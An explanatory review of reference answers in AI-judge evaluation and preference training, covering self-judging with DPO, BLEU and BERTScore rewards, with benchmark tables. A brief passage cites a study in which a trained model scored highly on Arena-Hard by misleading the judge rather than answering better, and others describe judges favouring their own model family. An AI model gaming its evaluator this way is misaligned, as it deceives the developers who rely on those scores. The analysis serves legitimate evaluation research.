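A model-written reference might favour responses from the same model family, because models from one family tend to phrase and arrange answers alike. Evidence on this exact question is scarce. The restyling experiment shows that resemblance in style can affect a verdict, but it created the resemblance on purpose. Shi and colleagues tried references from several companies' models, but they measured accuracy, not which family's responses won. Their RefMatch prompt would be the most vulnerable to this bias because they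 designed it to match style as well as meaning.

Judges favour responses from their own model family, even without a reference answer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared how much support different judges gave the same model's responses, and every family tested gave its own members extra support. Judges also assigned a higher probability to the words in their own family's responses, and accounting for this removed 61% of the effect.

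A reference could plausibly have a similar effect, because reading one model's answer makes similar text more predictable to the judge. A reference the judge wrote itself might then strengthen a preference it already has. This is speculation, since the study varied the judge and not the reference. Researchers could test it by having models from different families rewrite one reference with the same content and length, while keeping the judge and responses fixed.

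In *MM-CRITIC* (2025), models critique other models' answers, and a judge scores each critique against a reference critique whose score is fixed at 8. A test on part of the data found no significant bias toward the style of GPT models. Scores rose with length, and only models that wrote longer critiques on average scored above 8. Longer critiques may contain more valid points, so this doesn't show that the judge rewarded length itself.

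A reference's length has clearer effects than the model family it comes from. In HREF, human-written references, which were probably shorter than a chatbot's answers, nearly removed one judge's preference for longer responses. A long model-written reference could presumably strengthen that preference and so help verbose responses from any family.

### Several references instead of one

Using several references should make a judge less likely to mistake one writer's choices for requirements. How much this helps depends on what varies between them. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with Div-Ref, which has a model paraphrase a human-written reference ten times and averages the judge's scores. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores.

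| Reference | Summaries | Story endings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| One human-written | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Ten paraphrases of it | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Revised response | 0.41 | 0.35 |

Paraphrases change a reference's wording but keep its content. They worked best for summaries, which suggests that the wording of a single reference had been part of the problem there, although averaging ten scores also makes a judge more consistent. For story endings, ten paraphrases of the same plot were still worse than no reference, because they could not show the judge that other plots were acceptable.

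RevisEval can also produce several references by revising the response separately for helpfulness, accuracy, relevance, depth and creativity. A majority vote over the five resulting verdicts raised GPT-4's accuracy on MT-Bench from 83.0% to 84.1%, or about 14 more pairs judged correctly. GPT-4o-mini gained 0.6 points. These gains are about as small as those from voting over references by different models, and each comparison takes ten model calls instead of two.

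Examples of varying quality don't necessarily teach a judge to rank responses either. In a separate experiment, Yeadon and colleagues gave judges five human-marked sample submissions, ranging from weak to strong, before the judges marked 55 sets of physics essays. The average error of the judges' combined marks fell from 13.4 points out of 100 to 3.2, but the correlation between their ranking and the human ranking stayed close to zero. The judges had learned roughly what marks people give, and giving every essay a mark near the average would also have reduced the error. The human markers hardly agreed on the ranking, so even a perfect judge might have shown little improvement.

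For questions with several reference answers, *SENECA* (2026) has the judge rate a response against each one and keeps the highest rating. This suits tasks where different answers are acceptable. If the references were three stories with unrelated plots, averaging would lower the score of a response that resembled one of them because it differed from the other two. However, a single faulty reference can be enough to approve a faulty response, and every added reference increases that risk.

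## Training models on verdicts guided by references

A mistaken verdict on a fixed pair of responses only lowers the judge's accuracy, but when a developer trains a model on the verdicts, the model also learns from the mistakes. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over many examples, but a consistent preference adds up. As a made-up example, suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good responses 55% of the time. Out of 60,000 such pairs, 33,000 would train the model to write more and 27,000 to write less, so the model would drift towards longer responses that no instruction had asked for.

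### Imitation, then self-judging

Shi and colleagues trained two small models in two stages. One was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The other was Qwen 2.5 7B, which the team had given only basic instruction training. In the first stage, the team trained both models to imitate DeepSeek-V3's 60,000 reference answers for UltraFeedback, a widely used set of training instructions.

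In the second stage, each model wrote five responses to every instruction. It then judged its own responses in pairs, using the RefEval prompt with DeepSeek's answer as the reference, and produced 600,000 verdicts. The best and worst of the five responses to each instruction became a training pair.

The team trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the model at the start of the stage. For an instruction x with better response y₁ and worse response y₂, DPO minimises

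−log σ(β log[p(y₁|x) / p₀(y₁|x)] − β log[p(y₂|x) / p₀(y₂|x)])

Here p is the probability the model being trained assigns to a response, p₀ is the probability the starting model assigned to it, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant β controls how close the model stays to the starting model. The formula includes which response won but not by how much, so a narrow or mistaken verdict counts as much as a clear one.

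A faulty reference can therefore do harm twice, because the model first learns to imitate it and then, as judge, may favour responses that repeat its fault. All ten comparisons for an instruction use the same reference, so none of them can offset an error it causes in the others.

### What the reference added

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the two benchmarks in the next table, have an AI judge compare a model's responses with GPT-4's. Higher scores are better, and the AlpacaEval scores include a correction for length. Each row below "Imitation" starts from the imitation model and adds a different second stage. ArmoRM is a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

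| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-V3 | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE picks the pairs | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore picks the pairs | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM picks the pairs | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| Self-judging, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
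| Self-judging with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

DeepSeek's answers helped far more as examples to imitate than as references for the judge. Showing the judge a reference raised all four scores, but it was the smallest part of the improvement, accounting for between 5% and 16% of the total gain across both models and benchmarks. Llama gained 48.1 points on AlpacaEval, of which imitation contributed 28.9, self-judging 13.6 and the reference in the judging prompt 5.6.

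The gains of 5.6 and 4.9 points on AlpacaEval are well outside the published margins of error. On Arena-Hard the margins overlap, especially for Qwen, which gained only 2.3 points. These margins describe uncertainty in the benchmark scores and don't show how much the scores would differ after a second training run.

The comparison could understate what a reference contributes. The judge without a reference had already trained on DeepSeek's answers to the same 60,000 instructions, so it may have retained some of the information the reference would have provided. The comparison could also overstate the reference's contribution, because some of the gain may come from RefEval's extra directions.

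ArmoRM did about as well as the reference-guided judge on Llama and slightly worse on Qwen. Someone who already has a good reward model would therefore gain little from references in the second stage. Self-judging has the advantage of needing no preference labels from people or another model. It still depends on outside help from DeepSeek-V3, which scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, far above either student.

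References seem to be more useful to an evaluator that can interpret them. ROUGE and BERTScore used the same references but produced smaller gains than self-judging without any. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports a similar result for a different task, reconstructing a text from a model's internal representations. Training on pairs chosen by BERTScore slightly lowered two question-based measures of how much content survived, while training on AI judges' scores raised both substantially.

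### References from GPT-4o-mini

Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3.

| Training | AlpacaEval, DeepSeek-V3 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o-mini | Arena-Hard, DeepSeek-V3 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 53.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 40.7 |
| Self-judging, no reference | 67.5 | 42.6 | 53.8 | 41.7 |
| Self-judging with reference | 73.1 | 44.4 | 58.7 | 58.3 |

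With GPT-4o-mini's answers as references, including the reference in the judging prompt added 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard figure is hard to trust because it may reflect an unusually poor run without a reference more than the benefit of having one. In that run, self-judging gained only 1.0 point over imitation on Arena-Hard, compared with 11.6 in the DeepSeek experiment.

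In the imitation row, imitating GPT-4o-mini worked almost as well as imitating DeepSeek-V3 on Arena-Hard, but on AlpacaEval it was 25 points worse and barely improved on the original Llama. If DeepSeek's answers were simply more accurate and better at following instructions, the gap should show up on both benchmarks, so AlpacaEval's judge may be responding to something in how DeepSeek writes.

### Gains by type of task

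GPT-4o sorted the benchmark instructions into four groups for the main experiment. Compared with self-judging alone, references helped both models substantially on coding and maths, where an answer is often clearly right or wrong. On creative tasks, references helped Llama considerably but Qwen less. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model needs more training than this Qwen had received to use references well on open-ended tasks.

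This fits the judging studies, in which references helped most when a response was easy to check. But Arena-Hard contains more coding and maths than AlpacaEval, and the reference added fewer points there for both models. The benchmarks use different judges and scales, so the comparison is only rough.

### Rewarding word overlap

*BLEUBERI* trains a model without an AI judge. The model writes eight responses to an instruction, BLEU scores each against a reference, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. On 889 chatbot comparisons, BLEU with five references agreed with people 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% and 77.6% for two reward models and 65.1% for always choosing the longer response. BLEU did poorly on maths, probably because the same answer can be written in many ways.

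The next table shows average scores on four benchmarks, all judged by GPT-4.1 mini. Most methods made one pass through 5,000 instructions. "Longer imitation" trained for as many steps as the BLEU method.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Imitation | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Longer imitation | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
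| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU nearly matched the reward model on the larger Qwen and slightly beat it on Llama. The results with a random reward show that the gains didn't come merely from running the training procedure. But training the models to imitate the references for longer worked better than BLEU on both Qwen models and equally well on Llama, so scoring responses against the references had no clear advantage over copying them.

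Shi and colleagues have no equivalent of the longer imitation run, so more imitation alone might have produced part of the 16 to 21 points that their second stage added over imitation. This doesn't affect their comparison of self-judging with and without references, since both versions went through the same stages.

The BLEU method's results depended heavily on which model wrote the references. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 instructions, Qwen 7B reached 41.9 with references from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 34.6, almost where it started, with references from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, but the training runs cut responses off at 512. BLEU penalises responses that are shorter than the reference, so with Gemini's answers it was probably rewarding length more than content.

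Training also led the Qwen models to open many responses with "Certainly!" The larger model did so in 27.1% of its responses and the smaller one in 51.6%, although fewer than 1% of the references began that way. The paper attributes this to training amplifying slight tendencies already present in Qwen.

### Rewarding similar meaning

In *Learning from Reference Answers*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used BERTScore as the reward in a method called RefAlign. The model writes two responses, and training favours the one closer to a reference from Llama 3.3 70B. The table compares Llama 3 8B Instruct after RefAlign with the same model after imitation, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO. The figures for DPO and SimPO come from an earlier paper, which used preference pairs labelled by a reward model.

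| Training | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Average characters | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.3 | 26.0 | 1,977 | 22.3 |
| Imitation | 33.8 | 32.5 | 2,066 | 23.4 |
| DPO | 37.9 | 40.3 | 1,921 | 32.6 |
| SimPO | 40.5 | 44.7 | 1,829 | 33.8 |
| RefAlign | 47.0 | 38.9 | 2,433 | 29.9 |

RefAlign has the highest raw score, but it falls behind DPO and SimPO once AlpacaEval corrects for length. Its lead over imitation also shrinks from 13.2 points to 6.4, so about half of the original lead came from writing longer responses.

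RefAlign's reward can favor longer responses because it uses the recall version of BERTScore, which measures how much of the reference the response covers. Extra text can raise that score and rarely lowers it. To discourage length, the method multiplies the score by 1 + 1/(40 + n), where n is the number of tokens. That factor is 1.007 for a response of 100 tokens and 1.002 for one of 500, so the shorter response gains an advantage of only about half a percent.

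A separate safety experiment shows that the scoring rule can affect response length more than the references do. With the same references, the trained model's responses averaged 884 characters under BERTScore, 900 under Meteor, an older metric that also emphasises recall, and 411 under a metric that ignores length. The references still affected the model's refusals. Llama 3.3 70B often began with "I cannot" when a request was inappropriate, and the trained model adopted its tendency to refuse.

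### AI judges on both sides

AI judges produced all the benchmark scores in these three studies. Shi and colleagues used versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Zhao and colleagues used a version of GPT-4, and the BLEU study used GPT-4.1 mini. A model trained on one judge's verdicts can score well with another because it follows instructions better or because it writes in a style that both judges rate highly, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

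The results for ROUGE and BERTScore count somewhat against a pure style explanation. Training with either metric pushed the model towards DeepSeek's answers but improved it much less than training with the reference-guided judge. Both metrics capture tone and layout poorly, though, and an AI judge might reward those features.

Other results suggest that style is important. Shi and colleagues' best Qwen model scored 70.0 on AlpacaEval, while the official instruction-following version of the same model scored 29.9. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 74.1 and 58.0. A lead of 40 points on AlpacaEval but only 16 on Arena-Hard is hard to explain by better adherence alone, and it fits the suspicion that AlpacaEval's judge favors DeepSeek's style.

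In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a trained model could score highly on the Arena-Hard benchmark by misleading the judge instead of giving better answers. They also found that a judge's agreement with a stronger judge on fixed responses didn't predict how useful the first judge would be in training. Their comparisons don't cover reference answers, so they don't show whether a judge that writes its own answer first is harder to mislead.

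*BLEUBERI* is the only one of the three reference-based training studies whose main results include human ratings. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of responses from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen 7B. One rated the BLEU-trained version's response at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second rater preferred the reward-model-trained version's response in the remaining 47.5%. The sample is too small to show that the two versions are equally good, and the comparison did not include a model trained by imitation.

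The paper also used VeriScore, which extracts factual claims from a response and checks them against web search results. The BLEU-trained model did better than the other two on two question sets and about as well as the reward-model version on a third. These results are useful evidence about factual support, but a response can pass every check without answering the question asked.

A program can check some kinds of adherence exactly, for example by counting words or looking for a forbidden letter. None of the three studies includes such a measure in its main results. The obvious models to check first are Shi and colleagues' pair of Llama models, which judged their own responses with and without references. Program checks would cover only mechanical requirements, where references also helped LLMBar's judges little. For a request like the one about the cube, people would have to compare the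 two models' responses without knowing which model wrote which.
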